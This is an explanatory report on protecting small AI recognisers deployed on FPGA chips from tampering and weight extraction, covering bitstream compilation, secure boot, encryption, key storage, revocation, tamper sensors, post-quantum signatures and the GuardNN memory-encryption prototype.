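# Hardware-enforced security of AI models inside FPGA chips: whether a model can be protected from tampering and extraction

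## How a recogniser becomes a circuit, and who might attack it

A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip that leaves the factory without a fixed function. It holds a large grid of generic logic cells and wires, which become a particular circuit only when someone loads a configuration file called the bitstream. FPGAs are used in network switches, medical scanners, cars, satellites and particle detectors, mostly for jobs that need very fast answers or low power use. Engineers use them to run trained AI models for the same reasons, and often build the model directly as a circuit instead of writing a program for a processor.

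Hardware-enforced security relies on the FPGA chip itself to stop people from changing or copying a model, using encryption circuits, signature checks and keys fixed in the silicon. Most of these models are recognisers, trained to assign an input, such as a camera image, to a class, such as "stop sign". They are tiny compared with a chatbot and often run in places their owner cannot guard, such as on a roadside pole or inside a car that somebody else drives. Whether the protection works there depends on where in the chip the model sits and what the attacker can access.

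### What is inside an FPGA

The basic part is the lookup table, which stores a truth table, with one output bit for every combination of input bits. A table with two inputs stores four bits. If they are 0, 1, 1, 1, the table computes OR. Changing the last bit to 0 makes it compute XOR ("one or the other, but not both"). A table with *n* inputs can encode any logical function of those inputs, as *Real-Time Analysis of Unstructured Data with Machine Learning on Heterogeneous Architectures* (2025) explains. Next to each table is a flip-flop, which holds one bit until the next tick of the clock.

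Lookup tables could do all the arithmetic a neural network needs, but multiplication takes a lot of them, so manufacturers add ready-made multipliers called DSP (digital signal processing) slices. In AMD's UltraScale+ chips, one slice multiplies a 27-bit number by an 18-bit number and has a 48-bit register for the running total, according to *Real Time FPGA Based Transformers & VLMs for Vision Tasks* (2025). (AMD bought the FPGA maker Xilinx in 2022, and older papers use the name Xilinx.) Blocks of on-chip memory, called block RAM, hold larger sets of numbers.

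The wires between these parts are adjustable too. A small transistor sits where each wire meets the input or output of a logic cell, and the designer sets it to connect or disconnect the two, as the textbook *Parallel Programming for FPGAs* (2018) describes. The bitstream fills the chip's configuration memory, which holds all of these settings and the bits of every lookup table.

### From trained weights to a bitstream

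A recogniser for traffic signs, for example, is often trained on the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, which has 39,209 photographs for training and 12,630 for testing, in 43 classes of sign. Training takes place on ordinary computers and produces the weights, the learned numbers that determine the model's answers. These are normally 32-bit floating-point numbers, which take a lot of FPGA logic to process.

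So the designer rounds them to fewer bits, a step called quantisation. The loss of accuracy depends on how many bits are kept. *Quantization and Deployment of Deep Neural Networks on Microcontrollers* (2021) reports that 16-bit numbers did about as well as floating point on the traffic-sign data. With 8-bit numbers, accuracy fell by up to 1.1%, though by only 0.33% in a larger version of the network.

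Przewlocka-Rus, Kowalczyk and Kryjak (2021), in *Exploration of Hardware Acceleration Methods for an XNOR Traffic Signs Classifier*, used the minimum of one bit per weight, standing for −1 or +1. If the inputs are also −1 or +1, a single XNOR logic gate can do each multiplication, because the product is +1 when the weight and input agree and −1 when they differ. To add up the products of *N* pairs, the circuit counts the agreements *P* and computes 2*P* − *N*. For a 5 × 5 patch of the image with 18 agreements among 25 pairs, that gives 36 − 25 = 11, the same as adding 18 plus-ones and 7 minus-ones.

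Their network classified 96.3% of the test images correctly, compared with 99.71% for the best floating-point network they cite and about 98.84% for people. The rounding therefore loses some accuracy, but it saves a lot of memory. The layer sizes in the paper imply about 1.87 million weights, which would take 7.5 megabytes at 32 bits each and 234 kilobytes at one bit each.

The next step is to turn the rounded network into a description of hardware. Engineers traditionally write this by hand in a language such as Verilog, but open-source tools can now do most of it. *hls4ml* (Schulte, Ramhorst and colleagues, 2025) describes one that grew out of particle physics at CERN. The tool reads a trained model from a common framework such as PyTorch or Keras, converts it to an internal graph of layers, and simplifies the graph, for instance by merging neighbouring layers. It then writes out code from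 hand-tuned templates for each type of layer. A compiler, usually from the chip's manufacturer, then translates that code into a hardware description.

The manufacturer's software then turns the description into a bitstream. Synthesis converts the description into lookup tables, multipliers and memories, placement gives each of them a location on the chip, and routing picks the wires that join them. This can take hours. Schulte and colleagues report an average of 7 hours for one compilation step on an image-recognition network, or 3 hours when they split the network into parts and compiled those in parallel. The user needs only a few lines of Python, according to *Machine Learning on Heterogeneous, Edge, and Quantum Hardware for Particle Physics (ML-HEQUPP)* (2026).

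Similar recognisers can become very different circuits. Przewlocka-Rus and colleagues built theirs twice, for the same chip and the same clock speed of 100 MHz. Their own design handled 449 images a second and used 34% of the chip's lookup tables and 52% of its multipliers. A version built with FINN, an open-source tool from Xilinx, needed slightly different layers and handled 582 images a second with 6% of the lookup tables and no multipliers. In their own design, the weights of the convolutional layers (small filters that slide across the image) were stored in registers among the logic, and the remaining weights in block RAM. Anyone who wants to steal or alter the weights first has to know where they are stored.

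### Where the weights end up

A smaller network makes the arithmetic easy to follow. Suppose the input is an image of 28 × 28 pixels, so 784 numbers, and the network has 32 hidden units and 10 outputs. Each unit has one weight for every number coming in, plus one constant:

- hidden units: 784 × 32 + 32 = 25,120
- outputs: 32 × 10 + 10 = 330

That makes 25,450 parameters. At 8 bits each, they take about 25 kilobytes, or 0.2 megabits. The model fits easily on the smallest chip in AMD's low-cost Spartan UltraScale+ family, which has 1.77 megabits of on-chip memory according to the product table in *Conquer Complexity with AMD Spartan UltraScale+ FPGAs* (Samhoud, 2024). Multipliers are scarcer. AMD's selection guide lists 24 DSP slices for that chip, and one pass through the network takes 25,408 multiplications, so each slice does about 1,060 of them in turn. At 100 MHz, this takes only about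 11 microseconds.

In this arrangement, the weights remain recognisable as numbers in a memory, and the circuit fetches them as needed. Schulte and colleagues call this the Resource strategy. They also offer a Latency strategy, in which the compiler can build each weight into its own multiplier because the weights of a finished model never change. A multiplier that always multiplies by the same number needs very little logic.

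A weight of 0.375, for example, equals 1/4 + 1/8. Dividing a binary number by four shifts it two places to the right, and dividing it by eight shifts it three places, so the circuit multiplies by 0.375 by adding two shifted copies of the input. For an input of 40, it adds 10 and 5 to get 15. The shifts use no logic, because a fixed shift only determines which wire connects to which input of the adder. A weight of zero needs no circuitry. Because the weights are built into the wiring, the number 0.375 is not stored in the finished circuit's data memories.

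Wiring the whole network into the chip takes up space. Adding two 8-bit numbers uses roughly eight lookup tables, and the smallest Spartan chip has about 5,000 tables for those 25,450 parameters. Fully wiring even this toy network would take a much bigger chip, or weights that are mostly zero. Schulte and colleagues recommend full wiring for small models and warn that larger ones may fail to compile.

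Large models have the opposite problem. Ten million weights at 8 bits take 80 megabits, three times what the biggest Spartan UltraScale+ chip holds, so the designer usually puts them in a separate memory chip on the board and streams them in. This limit applies to small and mid-sized chips. AMD lists up to 239 megabits of block RAM and 717 megabits of a denser on-chip memory for its Versal family, which is more than enough for ten million 8-bit weights. At one bit per weight, they would fit even on the second-largest Spartan.

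Weights in external memory are badly exposed. In *Secure Machine Learning Hardware*, a review of attacks on AI accelerator chips, Lee, Ashok and colleagues (2025) note that an attacker can probe the connection between the memory chip and the accelerator, or remove the memory chip and read it in another machine, since its contents survive for a while without power. Some products deliberately keep the weights separate from the circuit. VectorBlox, a software kit described in Microchip's brochure *PolarFire FPGAs and SoC FPGAs*, puts a general neural-network engine into the FPGA so the user can swap networks without reprogramming the chip. Checking the bitstream of such a product verifies the engine but not the network.

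### Wiring that is still data

A model wired into an FPGA can be changed without making a new chip. In an application-specific chip, the wires that define the model are metal laid down at the factory. The metal in an FPGA is the same for every customer, and the path that carries an input, shifted three places to the right, to the adder exists only because certain cells of configuration memory hold certain bits, which were loaded from a file. Changing the bits that connect this path turns a weight of 0.375 into 0.25.

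An attacker may not have to restart the chip to change its circuit. *FPGA Bitstream Security* (Duncan, Rahman and colleagues, 2019) explains that most recent FPGAs allow partial reconfiguration, which means rewriting part of the circuit while the device operates in the field. Some also have an internal port through which the running circuit can read and rewrite its own configuration. Trimberger, who then worked at Xilinx, describes this port in *Trusted Design in FPGAs* (2007) and had useful purposes in mind for it, such as correcting errors.

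Wiring the weights into the circuit doesn't hide them permanently either. Finding 0.375 in the bitstream takes work, because the compiler has merged and rearranged the weights and manufacturers keep the file format secret. In 2007 Trimberger knew of no successful reverse-engineering of a bitstream, though he thought it risky for security-conscious users to rely on the process being tedious. By 2019 Duncan and colleagues could cite several published methods for turning an unencrypted bitstream back into a list of gates and connections. Getting from that list to a table of weights is a further step, but probably not a very hard one, since a neural network repeats the same structure and the tools that generate it are public. The secrecy of a wired-in model therefore depends on bitstream encryption, which Xilinx introduced in 2001 and other manufacturers later adopted.

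### What "burning" makes permanent

People speak of burning a model into a chip. What physically happens depends on the type of configuration memory.

Most FPGAs use static RAM, which loses its contents when the power goes off. The bitstream is therefore stored in a separate flash memory chip on the same board, and the FPGA reads it at every power-up. Duncan and colleagues note that an attacker can intercept an unprotected bitstream as it crosses the board. They also mention a remedy that Xilinx published in 1997, which is to load the FPGA once in a secure facility and then keep it on battery power for the rest of its life.

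Flash-based FPGAs, such as Microchip's PolarFire, keep the configuration in non-volatile cells inside the FPGA, so no bitstream has to cross the board at power-up. Burning means writing those cells, which can be rewritten later. Microchip's *PolarFire FPGA and PolarFire SoC FPGA Programming User Guide* (2026) describes three ways to write them: through a test connector called JTAG, from an external processor, or from a memory chip that holds the new image.

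Only antifuse chips fit the everyday sense of the word. An antifuse starts as an insulating gap, and programming turns it into a permanent metal link, which not even radiation can alter, according to Microchip. The model can therefore never be updated, which makes antifuse a poor choice for a recogniser that its makers expect to retrain. Duncan and colleagues say that non-volatile FPGAs in general are also slower and less dense than static-RAM ones.

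On static-RAM and flash chips, the permanent parts are small. AMD's chips have eFUSEs, one-time switches that can hold a 256-bit encryption key. Samhoud lists other irreversible settings for the Spartan UltraScale+ family, including ones that shut off the test port, shut off the decryptor or impose a lasting penalty after a tampering attempt. Even the key may be temporary. For example, the Virtex chips that Trimberger describes kept theirs in battery-backed memory, which goes blank once the power fails. In most designs the maker burns in the key but not the model, and whoever holds that key or its secret counterpart can replace the model. Owners want to be able to replace it because they may have a better one next year. However, Microchip includes permanent locks among PolarFire's features, and a designer who uses one to forbid all further programming also freezes the model.

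### Tampering, extraction and the root of trust

Tampering means changing the model, its circuit or its chip so that it gives different answers. Lee and colleagues cite experiments in which even a small amount of noise in a network's parameters changed its predictions dramatically. Model extraction means obtaining the weights, the architecture or a working copy of the model's behaviour without permission. A copy that gives the same answers counts even if none of its weights match the original.

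Security engineers usually add a third threat, that an attacker stops the system from working. Trimberger sets this aside for attackers who have physical access to the chip, because they can always destroy it, and no protection for the model can prevent that.

Every check is carried out by some component, which must itself be either checked or trusted. The root of trust is the part of a system that must be trusted without being checked, and every other check starts from it. The US standards agency NIST, in its glossary entry *roots of trust*, describes them as highly reliable components that perform specific, critical security functions and must be secure by design because everything else relies on them. NIST adds elsewhere that many are built in hardware so that malicious software cannot alter them. In an FPGA, the root of trust has to lie outside the configurable logic, which is blank until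 a bitstream arrives. It is a small block of fixed circuitry that holds the key, checks the incoming bitstream and blocks it if it fails. A flaw in that block undermines every later check.

### Six attackers

No protection stops every attacker. A threat model is a description of the attackers a protection should stop, including their access and equipment. Six types of attacker account for most of the threats to a recogniser in an FPGA.

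| Attacker | Access | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Remote user | Sends inputs through the product's normal interface and sees the answers | Copy the model's behaviour, or find inputs that it gets wrong |
| Co-tenant | Runs a circuit of their own on another part of the same FPGA, usually in a data centre | Infer the neighbour's weights or inputs, or cause errors in its computation |
| Thief with the device | Holds the board and has probes, an oscilloscope and time | Copy the bitstream or the weights, or load an altered model |
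| Thief with a failure-analysis laboratory | The same, plus equipment to open the package and to image or probe the silicon | Read keys or configuration memory inside the chip |
| Supplier | Makes the chip, the design software or a bought-in block of circuitry | Hide a malicious circuit (a hardware trojan) that leaks the model or falsifies its answers |
| Dishonest owner | Controls the chip, the model and the keys | Convince an inspector that the chip runs a model other than the one it really runs |

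A co-tenant is a plausible attacker because data centres rent out FPGAs. Lee and colleagues cite several experiments on shared chips in which a circuit placed beside the victim's detected or disturbed its activity without physical access. A customer who rents the whole chip does not face this risk.

The two thieves differ mainly in money and skill. Trimberger writes that extracting the key from a Virtex chip would require opening the package, milling away many layers of metal and scanning the memory with an electron microscope, all while keeping the key memory powered. In 2007 he wrote that people considered this beyond most adversaries. Chip companies own such equipment to find out why parts fail.

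Trimberger argues that FPGAs are better protected than other chips against a malicious supplier. The owner loads the design after the chip is made, so a saboteur at the factory cannot know where to put malicious logic. The owner can reduce the saboteur's chances further by building three copies of critical parts in different places and taking a majority vote. Nobody at the factory knows which chips will go to which customer either, so the saboteur would have to alter all of them, and thousands of other users might discover the sabotage.

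He was writing as an employee of the seller, but his reasoning is sound, if incomplete. He acknowledges that the security block is the same in every chip, so a saboteur knows exactly where to find it, but he argues that the block is small enough to verify completely. The manufacturer may be able to do that, but an ordinary buyer can't and has to take the manufacturer's word.

The factory is also only one of several suppliers. Duncan and colleagues list outside designers who sell ready-made circuit blocks, the integrator who combines them, and the programmer who loads the result, and each has some access to what ends up in the bitstream. Trimberger proposes comparing the finished design with the original, gate by gate, which would expose anything the design software had inserted. The comparison would miss a trojan in a block the owner had bought, because the trojan would be in both designs.

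Encryption and signing don't protect against a dishonest owner, because the owner has the key. If the owner signs an altered model, the chip accepts it as genuine, and stronger encryption would only make it harder for anyone else to inspect. Arms-control inspectors face the same problem when they have to rely on a measuring instrument that the other side may have built.

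## What manufacturers build into the chip to lock the circuit

A static-RAM FPGA loads its circuit from a memory chip each time it powers on, and if the device is somewhere exposed, such as on a roadside pole, a thief could have swapped that chip. Manufacturers therefore build in a series of checks, called secure boot, that the circuit file must pass before the FPGA uses it. Their manuals describe the intended design, which isn't evidence that the chips withstand an attack. The most detailed manuals are also hard to get. AMD, for example, provides the security manual for its Versal chips only under a non-disclosure agreement.

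### From power-on to a running circuit

Versal chips combine FPGA logic with ordinary processors, and a separate block of the chip manages start-up. According to AMD's *Secure Boot Flow* (2026), fixed circuitry first puts the test connectors, such as JTAG, into a secure state. Engineers use these connectors to read and change a chip's contents during debugging, so an attacker with access to them during start-up could bypass the later checks. The same circuitry also sets the start-up block's registers to zero to clear anything left from the previous session, and verifies the result.

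The circuitry then checks the boot code, a program that AMD fixed permanently in the silicon. It computes a hash of the code, a short value that changes if even one bit of the code changes, and compares it with a hash stored on the chip. By default, a mismatch doesn't stop the chip, which logs the error and keeps running until later software can handle it. To make the chip halt immediately, the owner has to burn a fuse.

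Once the boot code is running, it wipes the start-up block's memory. It can also check the temperature and voltage and run test calculations on the encryption circuits, but only if the owner has enabled these checks. It then starts processing the file in the outside memory.

The owner signs the file with a private key that only the owner holds, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The public key comes with the file, so an attacker could sign a different file with their own private key and enclose their own public key. To prevent this, the owner burns a hash of the correct public key into the chip's fuses. The boot code hashes the enclosed key and compares the result with the hash in the fuses. If the fuses are blank, the boot code has nothing to compare the key with, and the chip can load anyone's file. Burning any bit of this hash makes the chip require a signature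 at every boot from then on, according to AMD's *Asymmetric Hardware Root-of-Trust (A-HWRoT) (Authentication Required)* (2021), and the owner can't reverse this.

With a trusted public key, the chip can authenticate the file by hashing its contents and checking that the signature matches the hash. If a thief has changed even one weight of the recogniser, the hash no longer matches the signature, and the thief can't make a new signature without the private key. The boot code checks a small program called the loader this way, and the loader then checks everything else, including the bitstream. AMD's *Versal Authentication Support* (2025) describes a faster option, in which the loader checks one signature on a list of hashes and then compares the hash of each part of the file with its entry in the list.

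Decryption comes after authentication, as AMD's *Security* (2022) explains for the loader. The chip uses AES, the standard cipher for bulk data, with a 256-bit key that the owner has stored on the chip. Without encryption, the chip still runs only approved models, but a thief can copy the model from the memory chip and start reverse-engineering it. An attacker can also work out the key by measuring the decryptor's power use as it processes enough files, but checking the signature first keeps the attacker from feeding it files of their choice.

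The chip then loads the decrypted bitstream into its configuration memory. Engineers can normally copy this memory out of an FPGA for debugging, which is called read-back, so if read-back stayed on, anyone who could connect a cable to the chip could extract the model. On the older Virtex chips that Trimberger describes, loading an encrypted bitstream automatically disables both read-back and partial reconfiguration, and any attempt to read or write the key erases all keys and the whole configuration. However, Xilinx's (2022) guide to the Zynq UltraScale+, another chip with built-in processors, lists disabling JTAG among the measures that designers must include themselves. These measures take effect only after the secure boot, when the design becomes active.

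### Why encryption alone doesn't stop tampering

Attackers can usefully change a file they can't read if it is encrypted with AES in counter mode, a common way of using AES. Altera's Agilex 5 chips decrypt bitstreams in this mode, according to Frost's *Security*, a technology brief from the company. AES turns the key into a long stream of random-looking bits. The encryption software combines each bit of the file with one bit of the stream by XOR, which flips the file's bit wherever the stream has a 1. The chip produces the same stream and flips the same bits back.

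For example, the lookup table for OR stores 0111. If the matching piece of the stream is 1010, the encrypted file contains 1101. An attacker flips the last bit to make 1100, which the chip combines with 1010 to get 0110, the table for XOR. The attacker has changed the circuit without learning the key or the stream. They can find out which bit of the file to flip by compiling test designs for the same type of chip.

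Altera closes this gap by requiring anyone who uses encryption to use authentication too. Intel's *Security Overview for SDM-Based FPGA Devices* (2025) states that owners must enable authentication before any other security feature and can't turn it off afterward. (Intel owned Altera for about a decade, so many Altera manuals carry Intel's name.) The design software encrypts the bitstream and then signs it, so a flipped bit in the encrypted bitstream invalidates the signature.

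AMD's Versal chips use a variant of counter mode called GCM, which adds a tag to the encrypted data. The tag is a kind of checksum that only someone with the secret key can compute. A Versal chip can therefore detect a flipped bit even in an unsigned file, and AMD offers a boot mode that relies on the tag alone. The tag doesn't cover the file's header, so in this mode the chip ignores any security settings there and uses the ones set in its fuses instead.

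The more serious weakness is that the same secret key makes and checks the tag, so a thief who extracts it from a chip can both read the model and forge a new one. A chip that checks signatures holds only a hash of a public key, which is useless for forging. AMD lets owners require both a signature and encryption. Requiring both seems the sensible choice for a recogniser in a public place.

Encrypting a model also doesn't make the chip reject unencrypted ones. On Versal, the owner has to burn separate fuse bits to enforce that, according to AMD's *Symmetric Hardware Root-of-Trust (S-HWRoT) Boot Mode (Encryption Required)* (2021). Intel's Stratix 10 chips also don't authenticate the owner's bitstream until the owner burns the fuses, according to Intel's guide. If the owner forgets to burn them, a thief can't read the encrypted traffic-sign model but may be able to replace it, which could do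 more harm than copying it.

### What a successful boot establishes

If all of this works as described, the circuit in the chip comes from someone who holds the private key, nobody altered it before it was loaded, and the file outside the chip is unreadable. This defeats a thief who copies or swaps the memory chip on the board.

Checking the hash and signature doesn't establish that the model is any good, because the calculations are the same for a network that recognises 99% of signs and for one that somebody has trained to misread a stop sign with a yellow sticker on it. Microchip's *PolarFire FPGA and PolarFire SoC FPGA Security* claims that design security assures that the user's design "operates as intended, for the life of the product". That is too strong for a model that was already faulty when the owner signed it, since the lock protects the faults from alteration along with everything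 else.

Weights that are loaded later from external memory need a separate check. Frost describes on-chip services that Altera's customers can use for this, including one that hashes data in memory and compares the result with an expected value.

The owner also has to trust the manufacturer. Altera's chips have a built-in security processor, the Secure Device Manager, which runs firmware as well as fixed boot code. On Stratix 10, Intel must sign this firmware, whatever the owner has chosen for their own bitstream. Owners of the newer Agilex 7 can add their own signature to the firmware, which gives them some control over which version runs (Intel, 2023). AMD's loader, by contrast, is part of the image that the owner signs.

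AMD lists dozens of certificates from an outside programme, run by NIST, that tests whether a product computes standard algorithms such as AES and SHA-3 correctly. A correct AES circuit may still leak its key through its power use, so the certificates are weak evidence that a chip resists an attacker who measures the power. AMD itself writes that anyone with enough time and money can compromise any system.

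### Where the key lives

Everything so far depends on the AES key being safe inside the chip. Owners can choose where to store it, and each location has drawbacks.

Fuses are the simplest mechanism. A Versal chip has a block of 256 fuses for the key, and additional fuses that disable reading and writing, according to AMD's *eFUSE Key* (2026). The fuses hold the key without power, but the owner can't change it once it is set, and a laboratory can examine an unpowered chip for as long as it needs.

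Battery-backed memory loses its contents when its power fails, and AMD's *Battery-Backed RAM Key* (2026) notes that the chip can also erase it in response to tampering. The drawback is that every board needs a battery, and a recogniser whose battery dies can't decrypt its model until someone reloads the key.

A physically unclonable function (PUF) means the chip doesn't have to store its most important key. No two chips are manufactured exactly alike, and a PUF turns the tiny differences into a number. One type uses ordinary static memory. When the power comes on, each memory cell settles at 0 or 1, and most cells usually settle at the same value each time because their transistors don't quite match. The pattern differs from chip to chip but stays nearly the same for any one chip.

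The key must be exact, because one wrong bit makes decryption fail, so the chip uses helper data to correct errors in the cells' start-up pattern. Suppose five cells start up as 10110 and have to reproduce a single key bit, 1. The chip repeats the key bit five times, 11111, combines it with the cells by XOR and stores the result, 01001, as helper data. Years later, on a hot day, the third cell flips and the pattern reads 10010. Combining that with the helper data gives 11011, and the majority is still 1. If the start-up patterns are truly random, a thief who reads the helper data learns nothing about the key bit, since the cells could have been 10110 for a key bit of 1 or 01001 for a 0. Real chips apply the same principle with more efficient codes. AMD's *Zynq UltraScale+ MPSoC PUF Helper Data* (2022) states that the helper data lets the chip recreate its key over the full range of guaranteed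 temperatures and voltages for the life of the part.

Designers normally use the PUF's number to encrypt the AES key rather than to encrypt the bitstream directly. AMD calls the plain AES key "red" and the encrypted one "black". Xilinx (2021) notes that nobody, including the user, can read the PUF's key. The black key is useless on any other chip, so the owner can store it in fuses, in battery-backed memory or even in the boot file, as AMD's *Black Key* (2021) describes. According to Microchip's *SRAM Physically Unclonable Function (SRAM-PUF)*, the company's chips extract PUF keys only when they need them, so an unpowered chip contains no such key.

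| Place | Without power | Can the chip erase it? | Main exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain key in fuses | Lasts permanently | No, a blown fuse stays blown | A laboratory can examine the unpowered chip |
| Plain key in battery-backed memory | Lasts as long as the battery | Yes | Attacker must keep the memory powered while opening the chip |
| Key encrypted with a PUF | Encrypted copy lasts; the PUF's key disappears | Yes, if the encrypted copy is in battery-backed memory | Both keys exist briefly in the running chip |

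The PUF is the best of these against someone who takes apart a powered-off chip. It helps less against someone who attacks a running one, because the chip has to recover the red key before it can decrypt anything. In many products, every unit probably has the same red key so that the manufacturer can ship one encrypted file to every customer. A thief who recovers the key from one unit can read the model in all of them.

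Someone also has to load the key into the chip, often at a contract manufacturer far from the designer. Frost lists cloning and "overbuilding", where the factory makes extra units for itself, among the risks of this step. Altera addresses these risks by sending the key over an encrypted channel that ends inside the chip, so factory staff never see it. Microchip's *Security* advertises encrypted loading of keys and bitstreams for the same reason.

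### Withdrawing keys and old models

If a private key leaks, the owner has to make chips already in use stop accepting files signed with it. A Versal chip can store the hashes of three primary public keys. The owner uses a primary key to sign a secondary key, and the secondary key to sign the actual files. According to AMD's *Key Revocation* (2020), the owner can revoke a secondary key 255 times, burning a fuse each time. The owner can safely revoke only two of the three primary keys, because revoking the last one permanently stops the chip from booting.

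Intel's Agilex 7 uses a chain of signatures for the same purpose. A root key signs a second key, which can sign a third, and the chain can have up to three keys below the root. Each has a list of permitted uses and a cancellation number. The owner can keep the root key locked away and use a lower one for daily work, which limits the damage if an employee's laptop is stolen.

Old models are a problem even when no key has leaked. Suppose the first version of a sign recogniser misreads speed limits in heavy rain and the owner replaces it. The old file's signature is still valid, so a thief who kept a copy could load it again, which is called a rollback attack. On Agilex 7, the owner can prevent this by putting a version number in each signed file and raising a version counter in the chip when an old version becomes unacceptable. The chip then rejects files with version numbers below the counter.

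Intel provides four such counters, each with values from 0 to 63. An owner who retrained the model every month and blocked the previous version each time would exhaust one counter in a little over five years. Most updates don't need this, since an old model that is only slightly less accurate may not be worth blocking. The chip can't identify which old models are dangerous, so someone has to decide.

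### Sensors and erasure

An attacker who can't defeat the signature check mathematically may try to make the chip skip it, for example by dropping the supply voltage for a fraction of a microsecond at the right moment. Manufacturers add sensors to detect this. According to Intel's overview, Altera's security processor can monitor the clock frequency, the voltage and its own temperature. On Agilex 7, this active protection is available only on some versions of the chip, according to Intel's *AN 886*.

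When a sensor trips, the chip can lock itself or erase its keys or configuration. Such erasure is called zeroisation. In 2023 Intel was planning a "self-kill" feature for Agilex 7, which would wipe the chip and burn fuses so that it could never load a circuit again. Microchip's *Tamper Response* describes four built-in responses that the user's circuit can trigger, so a designer could connect a switch that triggers one when somebody opens the case.

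Erasing a recogniser from a Versal chip depends on software that must keep working while someone is attacking the chip. According to AMD's *PLM Secure Lockdown Flow* (2025), the boot code can clear only the start-up block, not the programmable logic, which holds the recogniser's circuit. To clear the programmable logic, the boot code has to alert the loader, which looks up the response the designer chose, clears the other parts of the chip and then has the boot code clear the start-up block.

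False alarms are the other difficulty. A box beside a road gets very hot in summer and very cold in winter, and its power supply may be poor. If the owner sets the limits too tightly, a heatwave could erase the recognisers across a whole city. Looser limits let an attacker push the temperature or voltage further without triggering the erasure.

### Post-quantum signatures

The usual signature methods, RSA and ECDSA, rely on mathematical problems that a large quantum computer could solve. Anyone with such a machine could work out the owner's private key from the public key, which comes with every signed file, and sign their own model. Chips stay in service for a long time. AMD (2026) promises to supply the largest Spartan UltraScale+ until at least 2045, and nobody can rewrite boot code fixed in silicon. According to PQShield's *Post-Quantum Secure Boot for Processors and FPGAs*, the US government's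 CNSA 2.0 rules for national security systems made quantum-safe signatures the default for software and firmware by 2025 and make them the only option by 2030.

For boot code, AMD has chosen LMS (Leighton–Micali signatures), which relies only on hash functions. To sign a single byte, the owner starts with a secret number and hashes it 255 times to get the public value. If the byte is 200, the signature is the number after 200 hashes. The chip hashes the signature another 55 times and checks that the result matches the public value. A forger could produce a signature for 201 by hashing once more, but a signature for 199 would require reversing a hash, which nobody knows how to do. The owner also signs a checksum that goes down when any byte goes up, so every forgery would require reversing at least one hash.

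Each secret number is safe to use only once, so LMS combines many one-time keys under a single public key, and the owner has to keep track of which ones they have used. This scheme would be inconvenient for a busy website, but it suits firmware. With 1,024 one-time keys, an owner could release a signed model every month for 85 years.

Support varies a lot, even within one manufacturer's range.

| Family | Signatures for secure boot |
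|---|---|
| AMD Versal, first generation | RSA, ECDSA |
| AMD Versal AI Edge and Prime, second generation | RSA, ECDSA, LMS |
| AMD Spartan UltraScale+, three smallest chips | LMS only |
| AMD Spartan UltraScale+, larger chips | ECDSA, LMS |
| Altera Agilex 3 and 5 | Post-quantum option in selected versions |
| Altera Agilex 7 and 9 | No built-in post-quantum boot |

AMD's *Spartan UltraScale+ Authentication Header* (2026) describes the details for Spartan, and its *Versal AI Edge Series Gen 2 and Versal Prime Series Gen 2* (2026) describes those for the newer Versal chips. Altera (2026) announced in September that Agilex 3 and 5 chips with post-quantum boot were shipping, but did not name the signature method. Altera's *Addressing PQC and CRA with Crypto-Agile Security in Agilex™ Devices* is the source for the restriction to selected versions. All four Agilex families have updatable security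 firmware, but the first check runs from fixed memory, which is probably why the older ones can't get post-quantum boot through an update.

Lattice, which makes small FPGAs, announced its MachXO5-NX TDQ family in October 2025 as the industry's first "PQC-ready" FPGA. Lattice's *Setting the Standard* (2025) lists the hash-based methods LMS and XMSS for authenticating code, along with the older RSA and ECDSA. These chips mainly control and protect other chips on a circuit board. For example, Electronic Design's *Secure Control FPGA Packs Post-Quantum Protections* describes one checking the main processor's firmware before the processor starts. A Lattice chip is therefore more likely to sit next to a recogniser than to contain it.

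Post-quantum signatures are probably the least urgent of these protections for the owner of a traffic-sign recogniser. They matter against an attacker with a large quantum computer, who will have more valuable targets. A thief who uses an oscilloscope to recover the AES key is a more immediate concern, and post-quantum signatures don't prevent that attack.

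## Research prototypes that protect the model's weights, and what they measured

Start-up checks protect a model only until the chip has loaded it. If the model is too big for the chip's own memory, its weights are kept in a separate memory chip, where an attacker can read or change them while the FPGA runs. Researchers have designed ways to protect the weights there, and ways to make stolen weights useless without a particular chip. Most of these teams measured how much the protection slowed the model, how much chip area it used, or how it affected accuracy, and only a few tested whether it would stop an attacker.

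### Encrypting everything that leaves the chip

Hua, Umar and colleagues (2020) designed *GuardNN*, an accelerator (a circuit for running neural networks) that works inside a machine the model's owner doesn't control. They trust only the accelerator. They assume an attacker may control the host computer, which determines what the accelerator calculates and in what order, and may read or alter the memory chip. The weights, inputs and answers are secret, but the network's structure is public.

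A malicious host would normally be able to order the accelerator to copy out the weights. GuardNN prevents this by having no command that outputs secret data unencrypted. One session works like this:

1. The accelerator and the remote user agree on a session key. The accelerator proves its identity with a private key that its manufacturer embedded in it.
2. The user sends the weights, encrypted with the session key. The accelerator decrypts them internally and writes them to the outside memory under a separate memory key.
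3. The user sends an image in the same way, and the host tells the accelerator which layers to compute.
4. The accelerator encrypts the answer with the session key, so only the user can read it.

If the host issues these commands in the wrong order, the user gets a nonsensical answer, but the host still sees only encrypted data.

The memory encryption uses AES in counter mode, which encrypts each value with a random-looking stream of bits. The same stream must never encrypt two different values. If a memory location holds 0111 and later 0110, and the chip encrypts both with the stream 1010, an attacker sees 1101 and then 1100 and learns that only the last bit changed. To avoid this, the chip generates each stream from the memory address and a version number that goes up with every write.

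An ordinary processor can't predict where a program will write next, so it needs a version number for every block of memory. It usually keeps these numbers in off-chip memory and has to fetch and check them along with the data. A neural network writes all the results of a layer the same number of times, so one version number is enough for the whole layer. GuardNN builds this number from two small counters on the chip, one for images and one for writes within the current image, so the third write for image 7 gets the number (7, 3). The weights don't change while the network is in use, so their version number can stay constant.

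When the accelerator reads a layer back, it relies on the host to supply the right number. If the host supplies a false one, the decryption only produces nonsense inside the chip.

Hua and colleagues simulated conventional memory protection and GuardNN on an accelerator modelled on Google's first TPU. Conventional protection increased memory accesses by 35.3% and slowed inference by a factor of 1.25. GuardNN, with both encryption and tamper checks, increased memory accesses by only 2.4%. They give its average slowdown as 1.05%, but this looks like a mistake for a factor of 1.05, or 5%, because elsewhere in the paper they report a 5% slowdown for one of the networks.

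They also built a prototype on an AMD FPGA by adding encryption to CHaiDNN, an open-source accelerator from Xilinx. They ran four image networks on versions of the accelerator with 128 to 1,024 multipliers, and encryption slowed them by 0.2% to 3.1%. Most of the slowdown occurred because the three AES circuits couldn't always keep up with the memory. Adding a fourth would reduce the worst case to 1.9%.

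The overhead in chip area is higher. Each AES circuit takes about 9,000 lookup tables, or 8.2% of what the unprotected design uses, so three add about a quarter. Even one AES circuit wouldn't fit on the smallest Spartan UltraScale+. However, a recogniser that fits in such a chip's own memory doesn't need memory encryption.

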